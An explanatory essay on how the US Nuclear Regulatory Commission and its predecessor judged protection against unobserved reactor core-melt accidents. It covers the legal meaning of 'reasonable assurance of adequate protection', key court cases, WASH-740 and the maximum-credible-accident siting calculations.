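# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges protection against reactor accidents that have never been observed

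## Reactor accidents and the problem of proving safety in advance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. Federal law allows a reactor to run only if the agency finds "reasonable assurance" of "adequate protection" of the public. The accidents that matter most to that finding are those in which the reactor's core melts and radioactive material escapes from the plant. When the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), licensed the first large commercial plants in the 1960s and 1970s, no such plant had ever had an accident like that. The first core melt at a large commercial plant came in 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when dozens of large reactors were already running. Regulators had approved them based on assumed accidents, experiments, calculations, records of lesser mishaps and expert opinion.

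### How a core melts

A water-cooled reactor runs on ceramic pellets of uranium oxide, which fill long, thin metal tubes called fuel rods. The core consists of tens of thousands of these rods, standing in bundles inside a thick steel vessel full of water. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two smaller ones and release more neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Most of the heat comes from the two fragments, known as fission products, as they slow down in the surrounding fuel. Pumps drive water past the rods to carry the heat away, and the heat makes steam that turns a turbine. Operators stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons.

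After the chain reaction stops, the fuel keeps producing heat because its fission products are radioactive and continue to decay, which operators cannot prevent, as the engineer Nick Touran (2011) explains. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. After that it falls much more slowly. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its core still gives off some 210 megawatts just after shutdown, 60 an hour later and 30 the next day. Thirty megawatts will boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second. For weeks after even a perfect shutdown, a reactor therefore needs water, pumps and power to drive them.

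In a loss-of-coolant accident, a broken pipe or a stuck valve drains the water from around the core. If the emergency systems that should replace it also fail, the water level drops until the top of the core is exposed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Core Damage* describes what happens next. At first, the steam rising past the exposed rods carries off enough heat to protect them. As the water level falls further, the exposed part of the core gives off more heat than the steam can absorb, and the rods, normally below 700°F, heat up to between 1,500 and 1,800°F. The rods' zirconium tubes swell and split. At still higher temperatures, the zirconium reacts with the steam, which adds more heat and produces hydrogen, which can burn or explode. Eventually the fuel melts and slumps to the bottom of the vessel.

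A melted core ruins the plant's owner financially but does little harm to the public unless it gets out of the plant. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's own account of its past, describes the escape routes that worried engineers in the late 1960s. The molten fuel might burn through the vessel and then through the concrete floor of the building, which became known as the "China syndrome". It might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or give off substances that combined to cause a chemical explosion. Larger reactors made the problem worse because they produced more decay heat and the manufacturers had not enlarged the surrounding buildings in proportion.

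### Barriers and defense in depth

Radioactive material has to pass several barriers before it reaches anyone. The ceramic pellets hold most of it. The metal tube around them, called the cladding, seals in what the pellets release, though the NRC's *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*, a training text, allows for pinhole leaks in up to half a percent of the tubes. The reactor vessel, with steel walls 8 to 10 inches thick, and its piping form the next barrier. All of this sits inside the containment, a building strong enough to withstand the rupture of any pipe in the reactor's cooling system. Distance adds further protection through an exclusion area around the plant, a thinly populated zone with evacuation plans, and a gap between the plant and the nearest sizable town.

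These protections accumulated over time. In the 1940s the AEC relied almost entirely on distance and put its test reactors on remote government land. A rule of thumb from 1950 would have kept residents 17.3 miles from a 3,000-megawatt reactor, which would have ruled out most sites near the cities that needed the electricity. Containment allowed reactors to be built closer to cities. In 1952 the AEC approved a naval test reactor 19 miles from Schenectady, New York, because a gas-tight steel sphere would enclose it. Submarine crews could not move away from their reactors, so the Navy relied on preventing accidents through strict training, generous design margins and duplicate safety systems. Commercial plants used elements of all three approaches.

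This combination is called defense in depth. The NRC's *Defense in Depth* traces the phrase to the First World War, when armies dug systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet another behind it. For reactors, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, define it as using multiple, redundant and independent layers of protection, some to prevent an accident and some to limit its consequences. They compare it to a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine, and safer still if the engines are of different types.

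Backups add much protection only if they fail independently. Suppose each of the four engines fails on one voyage in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in a hundred million voyages. But if one batch of dirty fuel can stop them all, the spare engines add very little. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the barriers around a reactor are vulnerable to it. Until 1966, according to the NRC course, regulators treated the containment as an independent barrier that should hold even if the core melted. Then the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert body that reviews reactor safety for the regulator, warned that in a large plant the melted core might also breach the containment. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen, a former member of the committee, accepted that this could happen if emergency cooling failed. Since one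 event could defeat the cladding, the vessel and the containment in turn, protection of the public came to depend on keeping the core from melting.

Drouin and colleagues reviewed some sixty years of official documents and found almost no guidance on how many layers of defense are enough. They also record a disagreement about what the layers are for. On the "structuralist" view, defense in depth is built into the regulations and into the plants that comply with them. On the "rationalist" view, it compensates for whatever the analysis of accidents has left out or got wrong, so how much is needed depends on how much engineers do not know. The rationalist view better describes the early plants, where extra barriers were a sensible response to ignorance about accidents. Adding those barriers did not, however, establish how likely an accident was.

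### Three classes of event

The NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025) sets out the three classes into which regulators sort abnormal events at a plant. Anticipated operational occurrences, such as a loss of outside electrical power, are expected at least once in a plant's life. The plant must withstand them without fuel damage and then return to service. Design-basis accidents are more serious and are not expected during the life of a given plant. The designer must still assume that they happen and show that any off-site radioactive release stays within set limits, even if some of the fuel is damaged.

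A severe accident is one beyond the design basis, in which several failures combine to badly damage the core. In the worst cases, the core melts and the containment fails. The rules have historically required much less for these accidents than for those within the design basis. Apart from a few direct requirements, such as emergency planning, the regulator's decisions have mostly aimed at making severe accidents less likely, on the assumption that defense in depth already kept their probability low enough. The regulator therefore relied most heavily on a judgment of probability for the class of event with which it had the least experience.

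### The AEC, the ACRS and the NRC

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to run the nuclear weapons program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and left the commission with three jobs: continuing to make weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency. The AEC took safety seriously, in large part because one bad accident could have ended the industry. But it also wanted nuclear power developed quickly. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, worried in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

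The ACRS was a panel of part-time outside specialists that grew out of a committee the AEC had set up in 1947. In 1956 it reviewed a group of utilities' plan to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee reported privately that there was "insufficient information" to assure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners voted three to one to grant a construction permit anyway, adding the word "conditional", and refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the ACRS into law and requiring it to publish its reports on license applications.

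Later disputes, especially one over emergency cooling, eroded the remaining trust in the AEC, and one critic compared its double role of developing and regulating nuclear energy to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". President Nixon also wanted a change. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974, he asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably faster. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and regulation to the NRC. The NRC opened in January 1975 and inherited the AEC's safety rules, its unresolved disputes and the ACRS.

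### What earlier accidents could teach

Several reactors had already had accidents. In November 1955 part of the core of Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I), a small research reactor in Idaho, melted during a test. In October 1957 fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons, and radioactive iodine drifted over the surrounding farmland. In January 1961 an operator at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, pulled a control rod too far out by hand, and the resulting power surge killed all three men on duty. The Lake Erie breeder also had an accident in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted.

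Nobody had observed the core melt in a large, water-cooled commercial plant, and earlier reactor accidents offered little evidence about how that would happen. EBR-I and the Lake Erie breeder were cooled by liquid metal and the Windscale reactor by air, so their accidents could not show how a core behaves when water boils away from it. SL-1 did use water, but it produced about a thousandth of the heat of a large commercial reactor, and its accident was a burst of power that lasted a fraction of a second, a different process from the slow overheating of a core that has lost its coolant. None of these accidents tested the emergency cooling systems on which the safety of the large plants would come to depend.

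Years of uneventful operation at small plants were also poor evidence about how larger ones would run. Walker and Wellock describe what the industry called "design by extrapolation". During the late 1960s, manufacturers went from designs of 500 megawatts of electricity to 800 and then 1,000, while the industry had operating experience only with plants of up to about 200. Between 1963, when a utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, and 1969, when it started up, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Builders of coal-fired stations had scaled up in the same way, and by the end of the decade they regretted it. "We hoped the new machines would run just like the old ones," one utility executive complained of his coal-fired units, but they did not.

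### The letter of 1956

The AEC had committed itself to a theory of safety well before any of this. On March 14, 1956, Libby, then its acting chairman, wrote to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. In the passages that Drouin and colleagues reprint, he said public safety depended on "recognizing all possible accidents" that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, designing and operating the reactor so that the probability of such an accident was "reduced to an acceptable minimum", and using a combination of "containment and isolation" to protect people if one happened anyway.

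This plan is hard to fault and already includes defense in depth, but nobody had the knowledge needed to verify that a reactor met it. An engineer can check each accident on a list, but has no sure way to check that the list is complete. Judging whether a probability has reached an acceptable minimum requires a way to estimate it, and the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) acknowledges that in 1956 neither operating experience nor safety analysis had advanced far enough to provide one. Containment would protect people only if its designers knew what a melting core could do to it, and the warning of 1966 suggests that they did not.

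AEC officials and advisers were fairly open that they could not prove reactors safe in advance. C. Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the ACRS, told a congressional committee in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". In 1967 Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, told the same committee that "no one really expects such an accident" but that nobody could rule one out with certainty.

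The AEC had too little operating experience to test its one early estimate of the odds of a worst-case reactor accident. Behr (2021), in *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, recounts that a 1957 AEC report guessed at one such accident in anything from 100,000 to a billion years of reactor operation, while conceding that "no one knows now nor will know" whether such figures were realistic. By 1962 the AEC could point to six sizable power reactors that had begun operation. Together, six reactors accumulate six years of experience each calendar year, so they would have needed more than 16,000 years to reach even the lower figure. Meanwhile, utilities were applying for licenses, and the AEC had to decide what could count as proof that a plant was safe from an accident that had never happened.

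## What "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" requires in law

Congress left the decision about how much protection is adequate almost entirely to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The legal standard comes from section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is mainly about what goes into a license application. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *License applications*, requires a company that wants to run a reactor to describe the plant, its site and its nuclear material. The company must also supply whatever else the commission considers necessary to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define adequate protection, and section 182 does not specify how certain the commission must be. The AEC described the required certainty in its regulations as "reasonable assurance". Congress later used the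 two phrases together in a provision of the U.S. Code on temporary operating licenses.

### What the regulator must find

Most American reactors went through two rounds of licensing, one before construction and one before operation. A company could apply for a construction permit with an unfinished design. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, summarizes the test in section 50.35 of the regulations. The agency could grant the permit while safety questions remained open if it had reasonable assurance that they would be resolved satisfactorily by the end of construction and that the plant could eventually run "without undue risk" to the public.

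Before a company with a construction permit may operate its plant, it must submit a complete final safety analysis, under a later paragraph of the same section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of construction permits*. The agency must then find that the final design provides reasonable assurance that operating the plant will not endanger the public.

Section 50.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of operating license*, lists all the findings the NRC must make in the second round of licensing. The NRC must find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit and that the plant will run as the application describes. It must have reasonable assurance that the plant can operate "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that the operator will follow the regulations. The company must also be technically qualified and,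 unless it is an electric utility, financially qualified. Granting the license must not be "inimical" to national security or public health.

Regulators and courts treat "adequate protection", "without undue risk" and "without endangering" as the same test. In 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to the NRC, accepted that the statute's wording and the regulation's wording were interchangeable.

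The finding combines three questions: how safe the plant must be, how sure of that the regulator must be, and who must supply the proof. Adequate protection is the required level of safety, and reasonable assurance is the required confidence that the plant reaches it. A plant can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose engineers estimate the yearly chance of a serious release at one in a million for one design, using a computer model that nobody has checked against an experiment. They estimate it at one in 100,000 for a second design, based on equipment with a long record. A regulator could sensibly license the second design and turn down the first, even though the first design's estimated risk is ten times lower.

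The applicant must prove that a plant would provide adequate protection. The NRC can refuse a license without showing that the plant is dangerous if the applicant leaves serious doubt about its safety. This burden of proof matters most for accidents that nobody has seen, since doubt about them is normal. It still applies despite the recent push for faster licensing. Under a rule described in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies may support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still demonstrate compliance and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the proposed one that could affect safety.

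### The Fermi 1 dispute

The first contested licensing case under the 1954 Act was about when the applicant had to produce this proof. It concerned Fermi 1, a breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The AEC had granted it a conditional construction permit in 1956 despite the ACRS's doubts. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, recounts that several labor unions intervened, arguing that the reactor would put their members' health, safety and property at risk. The AEC held formal hearings and reaffirmed the permit in 1959.

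The AEC made two findings that are hard to reconcile. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It also found that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of fission products. It expected research to settle the matter before the plant started up. The appeals court in Washington set the permit aside in 1960, and the AEC and the company took the case to the Supreme Court.

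The Supreme Court restored the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice William Brennan's majority opinion held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. The AEC would have to make a definite finding of adequate protection before it let the reactor run. For a construction permit, it needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type proposed could operate safely at that location. The majority also held that the AEC did not need "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city, and it would not assume that the agency would neglect its duty when the company applied to operate.

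Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He argued that the Act treated a construction permit as a license and provided no separate safety test for the operating stage, so the AEC had to make the safety finding before construction "or not at all". He cited the 1954 Senate debate, in which Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed an amendment to prevent companies from investing in a plant before the safety review. Humphrey withdrew it when Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the bill's manager, assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent. Douglas also wrote that once a company has spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

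The majority's reading suited a new technology, because some of the evidence about a first-of-a-kind reactor comes only from building and testing it. Requiring complete proof before construction could have ruled out any new design. But Douglas was right that regulators face pressure to license a plant once it is built. In a 1979 case about a plant in Indiana, the appeals court conceded that the inertia of a finished plant might have "practical force in some instances", though it would not turn that tendency into "a presumption of infidelity to duty". Regulators could still refuse. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board denied an operating license to the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality control, then approved the plant later that year after further hearings. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined license, which settles most safety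 questions before construction begins and so comes closer to the procedure Douglas wanted.

The AEC eventually found that Fermi 1 was safe enough to run, and the reactor started up at low power in 1963. In October 1966, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The plate was one of several that the builders had added late as an extra precaution in case fuel melted. The accident injured nobody and caused no abnormal release outside the plant, but it bore out the committee's worry that engineers knew too little about this kind of reactor. The AEC could reply that it had promised to protect the public, not to prevent core damage, and that it had kept that promise. However, one accident that didn't harm the public cannot show how close the next would come to doing so.

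### How sure is sure enough

The courts have consistently refused to read "reasonable assurance" as near-certainty. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976), opponents of a Virginia plant with a geological fault beneath it argued that the company had to prove the site safe beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction. The appeals court in Washington disagreed and accepted the licensing board's lower standard, a clear preponderance of the evidence.

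The preponderance of the evidence standard, which means "more likely than not", applies to disputed facts, such as whether a fault is likely to move. It does not allow the NRC to license a plant with a 51 percent chance of being safe, because the regulator must still decide whether those facts, together with the plant's safety margins, add up to reasonable assurance. Much of the protection against error therefore comes from the margins, and a plant with thin margins would need much better evidence.

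In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the NRC's instruction that its licensing boards assume nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radioactive material into the environment, although the country had no permanent storage site. The Court reasoned that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise at the frontiers of science. The case arose under environmental law, so it did not interpret adequate protection, but its reasoning fits severe accidents closely. An uncomfortable consequence of that reasoning is that judges examine the NRC's predictions least closely where the agency has the least experience to support them.

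The NRC rejected a numerical threshold for reasonable assurance in 2009. The owner of Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant that started up in 1969, had applied to run it for another 20 years. Water had corroded the steel shell of the plant's containment, and citizens' groups wanted the owner to show with 95 percent confidence that the remaining metal was thick enough. The commission replied that reasonable assurance does not correspond to 95 percent confidence or any other percentage, but depends on sound technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. A federal appeals court upheld the license renewal in 2011.

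The commission's refusal is easier to defend for a core melt than for a steel wall. No one can justify a confidence level for an accident sequence without data, but inspectors can measure a wall at many points and calculate the uncertainty in the result. Even for the wall, the commission had a fair argument that 95 percent confidence in one measurement does not establish 95 percent confidence in the plant's safety, which also depends on the load the shell must bear and the spare strength in its design. Still, where the data permit a confidence level, calculating one makes the regulator's judgment easier to check.

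People have asked whether these rulings still hold after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The effect on adequate protection is probably modest, because the Court left deferential review of an agency's factual judgments in place and recognized that Congress sometimes uses a broad term to give an agency discretion. Section 182 looks like such a case. In 1968 the appeals court in Washington had already described the Act as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the regulator. The Supreme Court also repeated the "most deferential" language of *Baltimore Gas* in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over a railway in Utah. Judges may now review purely legal questions more independently,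 such as whether the NRC may consider cost, but they have little new reason to redo the agency's technical estimates, such as how a melting core behaves.

### When cost may count

As knowledge about accidents improves, the NRC may want changes to plants it has already approved. A new safety requirement for such a plant is called a backfit. Backfits can be expensive, especially if the owner has to shut the plant down to install them. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that required it to compare the costs and benefits of most backfits.

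The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, challenged the rule. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the appeals court in Washington struck it down because its wording could be read to let the agency weigh costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The judges held that section 182 of the Act sets a minimum level of protection that the NRC must secure whatever the cost to the owner, though adequate protection need not mean zero risk. Section 161 allows the agency to reduce danger beyond that minimum, and it may consider cost when it does so.

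The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the group sued again, arguing, among other things, that the agency had still not defined adequate protection. The same court upheld the new version in 1989. It reasoned that because Congress had given no specific guidance, the commission could judge adequate protection case by case, using its technical expertise and all the relevant information.

*Backfitting*, in the current Code of Federal Regulations, requires an ordinary backfit to bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, the commission has explained "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree" but has set no general threshold.

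Neither test applies when the agency is enforcing an existing rule or license, when it must act to secure adequate protection, or when it is "defining or redefining" the level of protection that counts as adequate. The agency must document its reasons for using an exception, but in an emergency it may act first and document them afterwards. If two measures would both provide adequate protection, the owner may still ordinarily choose the cheaper one.

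Suppose a new study finds that floods at a riverside plant could rise higher than its designers assumed, and NRC staff consider requiring a $40 million flood wall. If they conclude that the plant does not provide adequate protection without the wall, they must require it or something equally protective, even if the wall would cost $400 million. If $15 million worth of watertight doors would work as well, the owner can usually install those instead. An owner who can afford neither must stop running the plant.

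Suppose the staff conclude that the plant is already adequately protected but that the wall would make it safer still. They estimate that it would cut the yearly chance of a core melt from three in 100,000 to one in 100,000, which they regard as a substantial improvement. Over the plant's remaining 30 years, the wall would prevent an expected 0.0006 accidents. If such an accident would do $20 billion of harm, the expected benefit is $12 million. Ignoring other benefits, that is well below the wall's $40 million cost, so the NRC may not require it.

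The river, the wall and the danger are the same in both versions, so the outcome depends on whether the agency considers the existing plant adequately protected, which it decides without a fixed definition. The ban on considering cost therefore depends on the agency's honesty in judging what is adequate. Officials who privately think a measure too expensive could call the plant adequate without it, and it would be hard to prove in court that cost had influenced them. Still, the NRC has used the exception for adequate protection, relying on it for some of the orders it issued after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

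### The presumption from compliance

In a 1990 memorandum, reprinted in the NRC's history, the commission said it saw no need for a general definition of adequate protection. It called adequate protection "a case by case finding" about a particular plant and site, made in light of the whole body of regulations. Its staff were then working out how to use the agency's new numerical safety goals, and the commission did not want the goals used to decide individual licenses.

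In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its requirements provides adequate protection, rather than working out from first principles how safe each plant must be. The commission restated this presumption in 1997 and described how new information can override it. The NRC can demand more than the existing rules require if an unforeseen hazard comes to light, or if a known hazard turns out to be much more likely than the agency thought.

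Without the presumption that a plant meeting the regulations is adequately protected, every licensing hearing could reopen the physics of emergency cooling. With it, the difficult question becomes whether the regulations themselves are adequate, and the commission judges that. For a severe accident that has never happened, experience cannot easily show that the commission's judgment is wrong.

*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* argued that this arrangement made the finding almost impossible to challenge. Opponents of a plant could not normally dispute a regulation at that plant's hearing unless they showed that something peculiar to the plant cast doubt on it. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could call it "generic" and study it separately while construction went on. By 1979 the agency had collected more than a hundred such problems and classed only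 17 as "unresolved safety issues". Robert Pollard, a former NRC engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that it had shortened the list by "a series of disingenuous techniques". If nobody had raised a problem at the hearing, the agency's appeal board checked only whether the NRC staff had dealt with it in a way that was "at least plausible".

Courts have overturned NRC rules, including the backfit rule of 1985, so the note overstated the case when it concluded that these practices together made a finding of reasonable assurance "irrebuttable". But the complaint about access became stronger in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* that only parties to a licensing proceeding may challenge the resulting license in court. The Court dismissed a challenge to the license for a nuclear waste storage site in Texas without deciding whether the license was lawful.

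Because the standard is undefined, the NRC can also describe very different rules in the same words. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the long-standing requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*, the NRC said the change would maintain "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". That may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it from the phrase alone.

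The usual argument for leaving adequate protection undefined is that a fixed definition would reflect only what was known when it was written. If the AEC had defined it in 1960 as a containment strong enough for the worst accident its engineers then considered credible, every large plant could have met the definition. The ACRS's 1966 warning that a melted core might breach the containment would have shown that the definition was wrong. An open standard let the regulator respond to such a discovery without waiting for Congress.

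This reply supports a standard that the regulator can revise, but it doesn't support leaving the standard undefined. The NRC could write a definition into its regulations and amend it as knowledge improved, as it does with its other rules. In 1989 the ACRS suggested an intermediate approach, in which compliance with the regulations would remain the test for each plant, but the commission would judge the regulations by whether the plants built under them, as a group, met the safety goals. Outsiders could then have measured the rules against those goals. In 1990 the commission preferred to keep the goals separate from adequate protection.

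In the same memorandum, the commission observed that estimates of accident risk were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, which was a better argument for caution than the need for flexibility. For an accident without precedent, calculating whether a plant met a numerical definition would still have involved much of the judgment that the number was supposed to replace. The AEC did not have even an uncertain calculation of this kind when it licensed the first large plants, and it based the rules for those plants on accidents that its engineers had chosen to assume.

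## Assumed worst cases: design-basis accidents

Because the AEC could not calculate how likely a core melt was, it assumed that a serious accident had already happened and required the applicant to show that the plant could cope. Engineers call this deterministic analysis. It needs no estimate of how often the accident occurs, but someone has to choose the accident. Choosing one that is too mild may leave the plant unprepared for what actually happens, and no plant can pass if the accident is too severe. The AEC's first study of reactor disasters described an accident too severe for any plant to pass.

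### WASH-740

Utilities were reluctant to run reactors without liability cover, and private insurers would offer no more than $60 million per plant. While Congress was considering a government scheme to add to this, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how much damage an accident could do. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory made the calculations, and the Atomic Energy Commission published them in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-740.

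The analysts assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth as much as the large plants of the following decade. They placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes their worst case as a sudden loss of coolant combined with the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment. They estimated that it could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Contamination could spread over as much as 150,000 square miles, an area larger than Montana. Congress set the government's share of the insurance at $500 million, which Walker and Wellock say the bill's sponsor chose rather arbitrarily. Government and private insurance together would have covered 8 percent of the damage.

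WASH-740 did not calculate the probability of a major reactor accident. Five years later, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) quoted its explanation. Some experts thought a number for something so uncertain would be meaningless and declined to give one. Others guessed, but their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000. All of them agreed that the probability was "exceedingly low".

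The public remembered the estimated deaths better than the caveats. Time magazine later judged that the report's example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown and held more fission products, so Brookhaven's estimates rose. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the missing probability of such an accident. From the few operating records available, the contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a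 year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

A second estimate, which combined failure data with judgment, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion per reactor-year. The contractor's figure was an upper limit, so the two results did not strictly conflict, but they differed by a factor of at least 200,000. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff considered the estimates useless. The AEC did not publish the update, which became public only in 1973.

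### The maximum credible accident

Every large plant near a city would have failed a licensing test based on WASH-740's worst case, so the AEC used a less severe accident. DiNunno and colleagues of the AEC describe how the analyst lists the foreseeable accidents at a plant, estimates the consequences of each and selects the most harmful one that is still "credible". For a water-cooled reactor, this maximum credible accident usually began with the complete rupture of a major pipe. The coolant flashed to steam, the fuel melted, and part of its radioactive material escaped into the containment. Unlike WASH-740's worst case, this accident assumed that the containment held.

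Calling an accident "credible" was an implicit judgment about its probability. An analyst could leave out a worse accident only by deciding that it was too unlikely to consider, and the AEC had no better way to make that decision than it had to estimate the probability of the accidents in WASH-740.

In 1962 the AEC wrote the method into its siting rule, Part 100 of its regulations. The rule, now in the eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, requires the applicant to assume a release from the core and calculate three distances from the reactor. The first is to the edge of the exclusion area, which the owner controls. A person who stands there for the first two hours of the accident must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, which concentrates iodine. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, weighted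 for the harm it does. The second distance is to the outer edge of a thinly populated zone, where the same limits apply to someone who stays until the whole radioactive cloud has passed. The third is to the nearest sizable town and must be at least a third longer than the second.

The AEC used the dose limit of 25 rem to compare sites. The figure matched an emergency dose that a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime, but DiNunno and colleagues stress that the dose limits were not acceptable doses for the public. They also explain that the AEC added the distance to the nearest town partly because accidents worse than the maximum credible one were "conceivable, although highly improbable", and a city would be hard to protect from one.

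### From the core to the fence

The assumed release comes from TID-14844, a 1962 paper by DiNunno and colleagues. The paper assumes that all of the noble gases (chiefly xenon and krypton), half of the iodine and 1 percent of the solid fission products escape from the core into the containment building. Half of the escaped iodine then sticks to surfaces inside the building. The rest stays in the air, and the building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents per day.

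The table follows one form of iodine, iodine-131, through these steps for a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat.

| Stage | Assumption | Iodine-131 (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| In the core | 25,100 curies per megawatt | 25 million |
| Escapes into the containment | Half | 12.6 million |
| Stays in the air | Half of that | 6.3 million |
| Leaks out in two hours | 0.1 percent per day | 520 |
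| Enters the lungs of a person 1,000 meters downwind | About one part in 4 million | 0.00013 |

The last step assumes a light, steady wind and stable air that hardly disperses the cloud. Each curie of iodine-131 inhaled delivers about 1.48 million rem to the thyroid, so 0.00013 curies deliver about 190 rem. Four other iodine isotopes bring the total to about 355 rem, above the limit of 300. The dose falls with distance, reaching 300 rem at about 1,120 meters, or 0.7 miles. TID-14844 gives 0.67 miles for a reactor of this size. The whole-body dose, mostly from gamma rays shining out of the building, falls faster with distance and is well below 25 rem at that point. The paper gives 10.3 and 13.7 miles for the two outer distances.

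The calculated dose depends heavily on the leak rate. At 0.1 percent a day, the building would take 1,000 days to release its contents, and the person at the fence is exposed to only two hours of that leakage. If the containment failed at the start and all the airborne material escaped during those two hours, the calculated dose would be 12,000 times as high. DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged that without the containment the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude".

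### How pessimism stood in for knowledge

Where the AEC's engineers did not know a value, they picked a pessimistic one. DiNunno and colleagues estimated how much safety this added. They held the leak rate constant even though the pressure in the building would drop as steam condensed, which could make the doses 5 to 10 times too high. About three-quarters of the time at most sites, the weather would disperse the cloud 5 to 1,000 times better than they assumed. They also left out the effect of water sprays and air filters inside the containment, which could cut the airborne iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000.

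The AEC applied similar reasoning to unfamiliar designs. An early draft of the siting rule, held in the NRC's files, called for more isolated sites for novel or unproven reactors, with the degree of isolation depending on the "lack of certainty" about their behavior.

Owners could also use up these margins, for example by building a larger reactor without moving the fence farther out. By the arithmetic above, a 3,000-megawatt reactor exposes a person at the fence to the same thyroid dose as a 1,000-megawatt one if sprays remove two-thirds of the airborne iodine. Equipment could therefore replace distance, but protection then depended on the equipment working.

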